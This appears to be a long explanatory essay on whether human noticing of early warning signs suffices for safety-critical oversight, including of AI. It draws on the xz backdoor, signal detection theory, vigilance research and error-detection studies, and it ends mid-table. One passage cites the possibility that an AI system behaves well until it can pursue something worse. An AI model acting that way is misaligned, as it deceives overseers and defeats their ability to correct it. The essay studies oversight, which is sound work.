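# Whether people who notice emerging problems are enough for safety-critical oversight

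## What the question asks and what oversight needs

Safety-critical oversight is the supervision of work that can do serious harm if it goes wrong, such as running a reactor, operating on a patient, maintaining software that millions of machines depend on, or training an advanced AI system. Alarms and checklists mostly catch the failures their designers foresaw. Catching the rest depends on somebody noticing a problem early enough to act. Lawmakers have begun to require human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Whether people who notice emerging problems are enough to keep such work safe depends partly on how common that ability is and partly on what has to happen after they notice one.

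### A slow login

In March 2024 the software developer Andres Freund was timing small pieces of code and wanted as little else as possible running on his computer. He noticed that the remote-login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on attempts that failed at once because the username was wrong. He traced the time to a data-compression library in a package called xz, then remembered an odd error message from automated tests a few weeks earlier. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a refused login took about 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 with the new one.

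The cause was a backdoor that someone using the name "Jia Tan" had hidden in xz after gaining maintainer rights. According to *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, the backdoor would have let an attacker run any program on an affected machine. Freund told the security team of Debian, the version of Linux he was using, then a list that reaches the other distributors, and then the public. By then, the tampered releases had mostly reached only test versions of Linux.

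Freund described himself in the report as "*not* a security researcher". In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences." The case is good evidence that an outsider whose job was not to look for attacks can catch a serious one, but poor evidence of how often that happens, since nobody can count the backdoors that went unnoticed.

### Detection, diagnosis, oversight and warning

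*Problem detection* means first becoming concerned that events are taking a bad course that may need action, before anyone can say what is wrong. Freund detected a problem when the processor use made him suspicious, although he knew nothing of a backdoor at that point. Diagnosis, which means finding out what the problem is, came later. He first thought, wrongly, that someone had compromised Debian's own copy of the package, and only afterwards found the tampering in the original project. His mistake did no visible harm, because telling Debian's security team early was sensible whether the tampering was in Debian's copy or in the original project.

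Detection and diagnosis are easy to confuse, partly because researchers who study problem solving in the laboratory usually give people a problem that someone else has already found. They measure how well people solve the problem, but not whether they would have noticed it. A good diagnostician may therefore be a mediocre detector. An undiagnosed problem is also awkward to report, because "these logins seem slow" is harder to bring to a busy manager than a named fault with a known remedy.

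*Early detection* means detecting a problem while people can still prevent serious harm. The *detection window* is the time from the first detectable sign until nobody can prevent the harm. For xz, the window opened in February 2024 with the first tampered release. It would have closed once the package had spread to ordinary servers and an attacker had begun to use it. The signs were also growing fainter. Freund found that the first tampered version had caused crashes and error messages in some set-ups, and that the next version contained attempts to work around them.

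An *observer* is anyone placed to see signs of a problem, whether or not watching is their job. *Oversight* means watching a technical activity with the authority and the means to change or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also bases its definition of human oversight on monitoring and intervening, and adds that oversight must be deliberate, with an organisation assigning people to the role and training them for it. By that standard, Freund was an observer but was not doing oversight, because he only happened to look and the distributors were the ones who could pull the package.

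Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the job. They explicitly rule out a mere observer, because someone without causal power can only watch the risk turn into harm. An operator whose stop button does not work is in the same position. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking and report the fault to the supplier.

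When the observer and the person with authority are different people, the observer has to give a *warning*, which means passing a concern to someone who could act on it. Disaster agencies use the word more broadly, for a whole system. The UNDRR (United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction) glossary entry for *early warning system* lists four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and readiness to respond. According to UNDRR, a failure in one element could mean the whole system fails.

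### Hits, false alarms and rare problems

An observer who flags every case will never miss a problem, but the flags won't help anyone tell real problems from harmless cases. Measuring how well someone notices problems therefore takes at least two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of real problems that the observer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the observer flags. The chance that a flagged case is a real problem also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all examined cases that are real problems.

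Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the first two at a working breast-cancer screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with a cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases they read. The radiologists caught 70% of the added cancers and flagged 20% of the added healthy cases. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, so half the cases they read had cancer. They caught 88% of the cancers and flagged 27% of the healthy cases, although the difference in false alarms was small enough to be chance. The settings also differed in other ways, since the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them.

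The share of flags that are real depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of 10,000 mammograms show a cancer, radiologists performing at the clinic's rates flag 70 of the cancers and 1,980 of the 9,900 healthy cases, so about 3 flags in 100 are real. With the laboratory rates and a base rate of one half, about 3 flags in 4 are real. The researchers picked the test cases, so the proportion in everyday screening will differ, but the share of real flags falls wherever real problems are rare. They are often rare. Most slow logins have ordinary causes, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

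An observer's hit rate can change because their *sensitivity* changes or because their *criterion* does. Sensitivity is how well they distinguish real problems from harmless cases, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before calling something a problem. A person who lowers the criterion catches more real problems and raises more false alarms, without getting better at telling real problems from harmless cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain this distinction with signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI systems' output for errors and unfairness.

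Someone known for having foreseen a disaster may be good at noticing problems, or may simply predict a great many disasters. One correct prediction is not enough to tell which, and usually nobody has kept a record of the false alarms.

### What "enough" means

For noticing to prevent harm, several things have to go right in order. There must be a readable sign, early enough to be of use. Someone has to notice it, and that person has to speak. Someone with authority then has to act, and the remedy has to work before the harm arrives. The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is a product:

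P(harm prevented) = P(sign) × P(notice) × P(speak) × P(act) × P(remedy works)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that all earlier steps succeeded. P(speak), for instance, applies only to people who have already noticed a real sign. Because the factors are conditional, multiplying them is exact even if the steps are not independent.

Gaube and colleagues give a similar list for AI systems. The relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and the intervention has to be feasible. They treat escalating a case as one form of intervention. Making speaking up a separate step makes more sense when the person who notices the problem cannot stop it, as with xz.

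The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Step | Probability | Chance of preventing harm if this step alone became certain |
|---|---|---|
| A readable sign exists in time | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Someone notices it | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| That person speaks | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Someone with authority acts | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| The remedy works in time | 0.8 | 0.34 |

The five probabilities multiply to about 0.27, so the harm happens nearly three times in four even though no single step looks hopeless. Finding observers who never miss a readable sign would raise the total only to 0.30, while making sure that someone with authority always acts would raise it to 0.45.

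Noticing is still important. If its probability were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the total would drop to 0.06, and most of the protection would be gone. But noticing can be indispensable without being the weakest step, so evidence that disasters follow when nobody notices does not show that an organisation most needs to get better at noticing.

"Enough" also depends on how reliably oversight must prevent harm. If the five steps are equally reliable, each has to succeed about 98% of the time to prevent harm in 90% of cases, and about 99.8% of the time to prevent it in 99% of cases. When failures are survivable, people can accept the lower standard and learn from the failures that occur. When a single failure could be catastrophic, even the higher standard may be too low.

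The steps also affect each other. Suppose observers lower their criterion, which raises the probability of noticing a problem from 0.9 to 0.98. If the extra false alarms make managers a little more sceptical, and the probability that they act drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the overall probability falls from 0.27 to about 0.25. These numbers are also invented, but a manager who has learned that 3 flags in 100 are genuine does have some reason to hesitate over the next one.

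The product is too pessimistic in one respect, because it describes a single pass through the steps and real problems often give several chances. Freund had seen the strange error message weeks before the slow logins made him look into it. Several people may also be watching, and an automatic safeguard may work when nobody has noticed anything. These extra chances help less if whatever hid the problem the first time, or from the first person, is still hiding it.

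### Four rival answers

People who have thought about whether noticing is enough, for AI in particular, give answers that conflict:

- Developers will see problems as they arise and fix them, which is roughly what the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) and still expected for many problems when he spoke to the podcast of 80,000 Hours in December 2025.
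- The ability to see such problems before they do damage is rare, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued.
- People usually do see the problems, but their organisations lose or overrule the warning, a pattern familiar from the histories of industrial and engineering disasters.
- Some failures give no readable sign beforehand, so that even an excellent observer has nothing to notice.

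These are claims about which factor in the product is low. Shah's answer is the most demanding, because it needs all five factors to be high at once, or enough repeated chances to make up for a low one. The others need only one low factor each, and more than one of them could be true of the same project. Shah himself allows for a version of the missing sign, in which an AI system might behave well until it had the power to succeed at something worse.

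The practical advice differs in each case. If few people can notice problems, a developer should look for those who can and try to train more. If warnings get lost, hiring sharper observers mostly produces more warnings that get lost, and the money would be better spent protecting people who speak up and giving someone the power to stop the work. If there is no sign to notice, the developer has to create one, by testing the system or building instruments that show what is happening inside it, or else limit the harm an unnoticed failure can do.

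## How a person notices that something is going wrong

Two people looking at the same readable sign can differ greatly in how likely they are to notice it. An experienced nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit was supervising a trainee near the end of her orientation. The nurse walked past an incubator and saw that the baby's colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She read the chart, which showed an unstable temperature. A heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. When she asked the trainee how the baby was doing, the trainee said he seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse went straight to the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

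The trainee had seen part of this. She knew that the baby's temperature had dropped at each of four readings, and had turned up the heat in the incubator in response. She thought the baby was getting cold, but her instructor took the readings as a sign that the baby was getting sick.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Rebecca Pliske, Beth Crandall and David Woods used this incident to work out how people detect problems. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) presented a first version of the work, based on 52 incidents, at a conference. For the full 2005 paper, they reviewed more than 1,000 incidents that earlier projects had collected from nurses, firefighters, weather forecasters, naval officers and others, and added interviews about wildland fires and gallbladder surgery.

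The incidents are people's memories of difficult moments, and the four researchers treated them as a source of hypotheses. They did not count how often anything happened, and they mostly chose cases where the signs were subtle, so their work gives no hit rate for nurses or anyone else. It also gives no false alarm rate, because nurses have little reason to tell an interviewer about a time they worried about a baby who turned out to be fine.

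### Faults, symptoms, sensors and frames

In the 2005 account, a problem usually begins with a *fault*, an event that threatens to block the outcome people want. People perceive a fault only through its *symptoms*. The infection in the baby's blood, for example, was invisible, but it caused mottled skin and a falling temperature. Symptoms reach people through *sensors*, which may be their own eyes or an instrument such as a thermometer. A person's *frame*, the story or model they currently use to make sense of the situation, determines which data count as symptoms.

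Some situations deteriorate so slowly that no single reading looks alarming. In others, the sign of trouble is that something expected doesn't happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraq had fired a missile towards him, but he noticed that no other ship was reporting it. Because he knew that other ships should have reported a real launch, he concluded, correctly, that the report was probably wrong.

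Sensors can hide a fault too. A temperature probe that reads no higher than 150°F cannot show that the real temperature has reached 500°F. If a colleague or an automatic system quietly handles the early signs, a slow problem can become an emergency without warning. Observers therefore need to know how their instruments fail. Another neonatal nurse was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar. The test strip read between 45 and 90, above the critical level of 45. She repeated the test several times, still did not believe the reading, and asked a laboratory worker to run a proper test, which gave a result of 25.

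A person uses a frame to decide what the data mean. The trainee could probably see the difference between mottled and normal skin. According to Klein and his co-authors, she lacked an alternative story, a baby with sepsis, that would fit the colour, temperature and bleeding. They describe problem detection as the moment when a person begins to doubt the current frame. This is circular, because the nurse needs the new frame to recognise the sign and needs the sign to prompt the new frame. They answer that in subtle cases, noticing the sign and reinterpreting the situation may be one mental act.

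That fits the nurse's description of her first glance, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher can explain any failure afterward by saying that the observer lacked the right frame. To make a prediction instead, the researcher would have to first establish which frames people have and then show them the signs.

### Do small discrepancies add up?

Klein and his co-authors were arguing against a 1986 model by D. A. Cowan, a management researcher. *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk* (Gregg, 2015) describes the model's three stages. During gestation, the problem starts to show in the surroundings. Once the discrepancies have passed a threshold and caught someone's attention, that person categorises the situation as a problem or not a problem. In the diagnosis stage, the person looks for more information and forms a hypothesis. In this model, the more small discrepancies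 there are, the closer the observer gets to the threshold.

Researchers disagree about what an observer compares the current situation with. Cowan emphasised what people want, while Klein's group emphasised what the observer expects. In intensive care, almost every patient is far from the desired state, so a nurse who reacted only to that gap would be alarmed all day.

They also doubted that small discrepancies add up steadily. Someone who has seen several odd readings without becoming worried has probably explained each of them away, and may now be more committed to the original story. If doubt does arise, it arises suddenly. The four researchers speculated that one decisive piece of evidence should therefore have less effect on people who have already explained away a series of minor anomalies, a prediction that can be tested. They fairly pointed out that Cowan had not built his model on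 real incidents, but their own choice of subtle cases biased the comparison. Incidents with plainer signs might have fit his threshold model better.

Gregg tested part of the dispute in an experiment with 24 neonatal nurses. Each nurse read 18 short case studies, which revealed seven facts about a patient one at a time, and could say at any point that the patient was at risk of infection. Some cases contained one risk factor, some three and some none. Without time pressure, nurses detected the problem about as readily from one risk factor as from three. Under time pressure, they detected it more readily from three. So one telling sign can be enough when people have time to think about it, and additional signs seem to matter more when they are rushed.

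The experiment also supports separating detection from diagnosis. When nurses first said that a patient was at risk, they named the right infection in only 55 of 202 cases. By the end of a case, experienced nurses identified the infection correctly 56% of the time and novices 42%, but experience had no clear overall effect on detection. With so few participants, a real advantage in detection could easily have gone unseen. The task also removed much of what made the sepsis case hard, since the nurses knew they were looking for infection and read the relevant facts as text instead of having to pick them out on a busy ward.

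### Expertise, stance and attention

The main influences on noticing in the 2005 account are expertise, stance and the management of attention. Expertise helps people make fine distinctions, but more often it helps them see that several small things are connected. It also gives them a sense of what is typical and what to expect. Without expectations, nobody can notice that an expected event hasn't happened.

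*Stance* is a person's general orientation to the situation. It ranges from denial that anything could go wrong, through confidence that the team will cope, to alertness, and finally to panic at every fluctuation. Skilled weather forecasters often begin a shift by looking for "the problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that will need watching, while less skilled ones tend to go straight to a best estimate. In about half of the neonatal incidents, the nurses were already watchful, but nobody counted how often equally watchful nurses missed something, so this does not show that watchfulness improved detection.

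Managing attention means choosing what to monitor, how often and with which instruments. Every check uses time or other resources. A surgeon who stops for an extra test prolongs the operation, and firefighters who radio to ask about the wind occupy a channel that someone else may need. Some interviewees handled this by setting a limit in advance. One surgeon's rule was to switch to open surgery if the team had not positively identified a particular duct within another five minutes. With such a rule, the surgeon doesn't have to notice during a difficult operation that the search has gone on too long.

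Klein and his co-authors also predicted that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will detect early signs of trouble more slowly than people who had to assess it themselves. The idea is plausible, but they had not tested it.

### Why an expert may miss what a newcomer sees

Expertise gives people more ways both to recognise an anomaly and to explain it away. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied operators handling real and simulated emergencies in settings such as nuclear power plants and steel mills. They found that many difficulties came from *fixation*, which means keeping an interpretation after the evidence contradicts it. The operators' interpretation was often correct, or at least reasonable, at first. When the situation changed, they discounted the new readings or explained them as harmless.

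People who arrived later often saw the problem. They met all the evidence at once and had not spent the previous hour defending an explanation. But they were new only to the situation, whereas the trainee nurse who missed the sepsis was new to the work. The evidence favours bringing in a competent person from outside the team, and gives little support to the idea that inexperience itself helps people notice problems.

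Fixation can be hard to distinguish from expertise, which makes it difficult to train people out of it. Like a fixated operator, the nurse who distrusted the blood-sugar strips held on to an interpretation and discounted objective readings. Her story appears as an example of expertise because she was right. If the laboratory result had come back normal, the same behaviour would have looked like fixation. However, she also sought an independent measurement that could have proved her wrong, which a fixated operator may not do.

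### Separating ability from willingness to flag

Interviews of this kind cannot separate an observer's sensitivity from their criterion, but signal detection theory can do so using counts of hits and false alarms. In Skinner and Giesbrecht's account, the theory places the evidence in each case on a single scale, where harmless cases and real problems form two distributions that usually overlap. The criterion is the point on that scale beyond which the observer flags every case.

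Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A common measure of the criterion, c, is minus half the *sum* of the same two z-values. If c is zero, the observer has no bias towards or against flagging, and if it is positive, the observer is reluctant to flag. The formulas assume that both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide.

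An imaginary observer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56, and a criterion of zero. If a manager who is tired of false alarms insists on no more than 1%, only the criterion changes, and d′ stays at 2.56. Since z(0.01) is about −2.33, z(hit rate) must be 2.56 − 2.33, or roughly 0.24, which gives a hit rate of about 59%. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real problems, and adds an even stricter manager.

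| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Criterion c | Problems caught | Problems missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 59% | 1.04 | 59 | 41 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1.81 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 75% |

The number of missed problems rises from 10 to 70 across the rows, yet to a manager the observer seems to improve, because a larger share of the flags are real. To keep catching 90% of problems with only 1% false alarms, the observer would need a d′ of about 3.6. That takes better training, better instruments or clearer signs, because telling the observer to be more careful about raising alarms doesn't increase d′.

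The theory also says where the criterion should be. If correct decisions cost nothing, an observer should flag a case when the evidence is more than R times as likely to come from a real problem as from a harmless case, where

R = (harmless cases ÷ real problems) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one case in 100 is a real problem and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, R is 99, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, R falls to 1, as in the first row of the table. Where a miss could be catastrophic, the threshold should be lower still, and people have to accept many false alarms.

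Evans and colleagues tested radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory. By the same calculation, the radiologists' average rates give a d′ of about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, while c falls from 0.16 to −0.28. These figures are rough, because they come from group averages and only some of the radiologists took part in both settings. They suggest that in the laboratory the radiologists were both better at telling cancers from healthy tissue and more willing to call something a cancer.

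Signal detection theory assumes that the observer already knows what counts as evidence. The accounts of framing address why one nurse treats a mottled patch of skin as evidence of sepsis and another does not. An observer with no concept of sepsis would have a low d′ for it, meaning a poor ability to tell patients who have it from those who don't. Moving the criterion, the amount of evidence needed to report a problem, would help little.

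### Long watches

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of the job that he built. Observers watched a plain clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. A session typically lasted two hours, with about 12 double jumps in each half-hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. The detection rate fell by roughly ten percentage points after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly.

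Other researchers have reproduced this decline many times, and Skinner and Giesbrecht report that it appears within three minutes in one more recent task. *The vigilance decrement* (Raymond Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

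Researchers still disagree about whether observers become less sensitive over time or only stricter about what they report. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Critics later pointed out that many observers in these experiments raise almost no false alarms even at the start, so their false alarm rate can barely fall when they become stricter. Only their hit rate drops, and the formula used to calculate sensitivity then shows a loss that may not have happened.

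Newer methods also separate out lapses, the moments when an observer is not attending to the task at all. One study using such a method found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, but Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies have confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses as robust. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity. The distinction matters when designing a watch because reminding observers of the consequences of a miss may loosen a criterion that has become too strict, but it can do little for someone who is not attending when the signal comes.

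### Rare targets

The Mackworth clock shows how time on watch affects an observer, but the rarity of the signal also matters. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. They varied the share of displays with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, hits and false alarms both rose, as one would expect if people had become more willing to say yes.

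In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of those misses may have been slips of the finger. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people fell into a rhythm of answering "no" and often realised a moment too late that they had seen the target. They caught many of these errors when they could correct their last answer, so an undo button is worth having. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that in a harder search, closer to baggage screening, people still missed many targets even when they could correct themselves.

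As an activity becomes safer, its observers see fewer real problems and become more likely to miss the next one. Adding known test cases to their workload can make problems less rare for them, and also shows how many they catch.

### Looking at one thing and missing another

In all of these experiments, people knew what they were looking for. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested what happens when they do not. Twenty-four radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, and the final scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them did not report seeing the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw it either, so the radiologists' training had not made them worse at noticing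 it.

Radiologists can also miss real disease when they are looking for something else. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, repeated the gorilla test with abnormalities that matter to patients. Of 50 radiologists who were searching a chest scan for lung nodules, 66% missed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and 30% missed enlarged lymph nodes. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a broad range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

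The two groups looked at the same scan and differed mainly in the task they had been given. Whoever writes an observer's instructions therefore helps decide what the observer notices, and an overseer told to check for one kind of failure may look straight at another without noticing it.

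## How often people catch errors put in front of them

Much oversight consists of checking other people's work, such as a research report, a piece of software or a colleague's settings in a cockpit. To test how well people do this, researchers often run a *planted-error study*, in which they insert known errors into some material and measure the share that people find. This gives a hit rate but usually no false alarm rate.

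### Errors in medical research

Medical journals send submitted papers to *peer reviewers*, outside researchers who advise the editor on whether to publish. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The trial had 607 reviewers, and between 418 and 522 of them examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about failures of peer review. Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

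The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular not to rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context. A faulty procedure is described in the paper itself, but judging the context presumably takes knowledge from outside it.

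The trial also tested training. Some reviewers attended a face-to-face course, some worked through a package on their own, and a control group did neither. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to 2022, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. That comparison comes from a single trial, probably the BMJ's. According to ASAPbio, a scientific-publishing non-profit, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so training may partly have made them stricter rather than better at finding errors.

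The counts may understate what reviewers noticed. In an earlier BMJ experiment, the editor put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was unknowingly one of them. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she explains that she listed three fatal flaws, offered to look more closely if the journal wanted more, and stopped. Her review was arguably sufficient, since one fatal flaw is enough to stop a paper. But this explanation applies only to reviewers who found a reason to reject. In the later trial, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. They had no fatal flaw to stop at, so their low counts probably mean that they missed errors.

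In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of a published report on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The report already contained many mistakes, so the researchers didn't have to plant errors and thereby decide how hard they would be to find. Participants looked for discrepancies, meaning statements that cannot both be true. One table gave a share of 200 patients as 18.1%, which is impossible because each patient accounts for exactly 0.5%.

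The readers missed 95.3% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Half of the readers were medical students, but the median number found by everyone else was also zero. Even people who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5%. Nobody noticed that the report implied a patient with a heart-failure grade below zero, which is impossible.

Readers missed errors partly because many did not look for discrepancies as Cole and colleagues had asked. Only 30% later described looking for them in both of the report's first two tables. Many had been comparing the treatment groups or interpreting the results, as people normally do when they read a trial report.

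Scientists who searched for discrepancies as part of a research project did much better. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 reports, and a senior colleague checked their findings and added some. Together they identified 479 discrepancies. Of these, 299 were spotted by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two and 69 by all three, an average of about 46% per scientist. The true rate must be lower if all four people overlooked any discrepancies. They may well have, since Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies in their chosen report before their readers pointed out two more.

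Peer reviewers' performance on real papers seems to lie between these two results. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### Programmers, with and without a prompt

In software teams, one developer usually reads another's changes before they become part of the program. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review a change that contained a security flaw. The researchers did not mention security.

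Eighty participants received a version open to *SQL injection*. The program pasted whatever a user typed straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter their own command. The other 66 received a version that let employees buy a negative number of holiday days, so the company would end up paying them. Both flaws come from failing to check user input, and both are easy to fix. But SQL injection is a textbook attack, and 52 of 80 people (65%) found it, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the holiday flaw.

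The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the holiday flaw did. Nobody had taught these 20 people to recognise either flaw between the two reviews, so they already had the knowledge they needed the first time but weren't alert to the problem. One explained that in the first review they had been "more inclined to look for code correctness". A few said they had seen the SQL injection the first time but weren't confident that it was a problem, so the warning seems to have lowered their criterion for reporting one.

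Years of professional experience made no significant difference to whether people found the flaw in the first review. People did better if they reviewed code often, or if they habitually thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own.

As a guide to oversight, the 2021 experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone who reviewed the code a second time had been warned first, so some may have found the flaw only because they read the code twice. They also knew from the warning that a flaw was there, which overseers rarely know. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) dealt with both weaknesses by randomly assigning 150 participants to different instructions before a single review. The code had two flaws. It could write a user's password and email address into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

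Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one (3%) found the logging flaw and seven (21%) found the use of MD5. Of the 41 people asked to review the code for security, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the use of MD5. Nobody had told this group that the code was flawed, so an organisation could give the same instruction routinely.

Two more groups received the instruction and a security checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had seven that the researchers had tailored to this code. Neither group did significantly better than people who received only the instruction. Most of the benefit seems to have come from thinking about security at all.

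Even among participants told to look for security problems, more than half missed the logging flaw and about four in ten missed MD5. Those who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The only participant who found the logging flaw without that instruction worked at a bank that warns its staff about card numbers ending up in logs. A prompt takes little effort and can help a great deal, but only if the observer already has some idea of what the problem looks like.

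Prompts can also narrow attention, as the radiologists' search for lung nodules did. The code in the 2021 experiment also contained an ordinary programming bug, which 76 of the 146 participants found on the first reading. None of the others reported it on the second reading, when they were looking for a vulnerability.

### Pilots watching each other

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat in the cockpit's spare seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every deviation from procedure that he could see. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. The crew or someone else, such as an air traffic controller, corrected 18% of them.

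The two researchers estimate that pilots deviated in well under 1% of the cases where they could have. Many deviations were trivial. A common one was failing to call out "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levelled off, which the autopilot still did correctly. In the 31 flights analysed for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, but 44 of the 518 put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or heading, that the crew then had to notice and correct.

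The correction rate depended heavily on the type of mistake. Crews and controllers caught 25 of 33 coordination failures between the cockpit and air traffic control, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman suggest that people more often catch a deviation when its consequences are obvious or it looks dangerous. A skipped check usually has no visible consequences unless something else is also wrong, so it doesn't look dangerous.

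The 18% figure may understate how often pilots noticed deviations, since a pilot may see one and decide to let it pass. When monitoring, captains corrected 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers corrected 12% of the captain's. First officers may have noticed less or been more reluctant to challenge a superior, but the observations can't show which.

Other researchers have measured higher rates. Dismukes and Berman cite an audit of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which crews detected and dealt with 63%. The rates probably differ partly because Berman deliberately recorded even very minor deviations. His record is also incomplete, because he was a lone observer with a notepad and some deviations are hard or impossible to see from the spare seat.

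### Comparing the fields

One of the better results comes from a study of spreadsheets. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to keep them from rushing. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors, which he describes as consistent with earlier studies of spreadsheet and program inspection.

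| Field and task | Who | Share found | What people missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review: nine planted major errors per paper | BMJ reviewers | 29–33% | Especially errors about the study's context | Schroter and colleagues |
| Published trial report: 39 real discrepancies | 260 readers, half of them medical students | 5% | Even the most noticed discrepancy escaped 82% of readers | Cole and colleagues |
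| Trial reports: 479 real discrepancies | Three scientists searching for a research project | At most 46% each | Most discrepancies escaped two of the three | *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* |
| Code review: one planted flaw, no mention of security | 146 participants, mostly software developers | 65% or 21%, depending on the flaw | Mainly the flaw without a textbook attack | Braz and colleagues (2021) |
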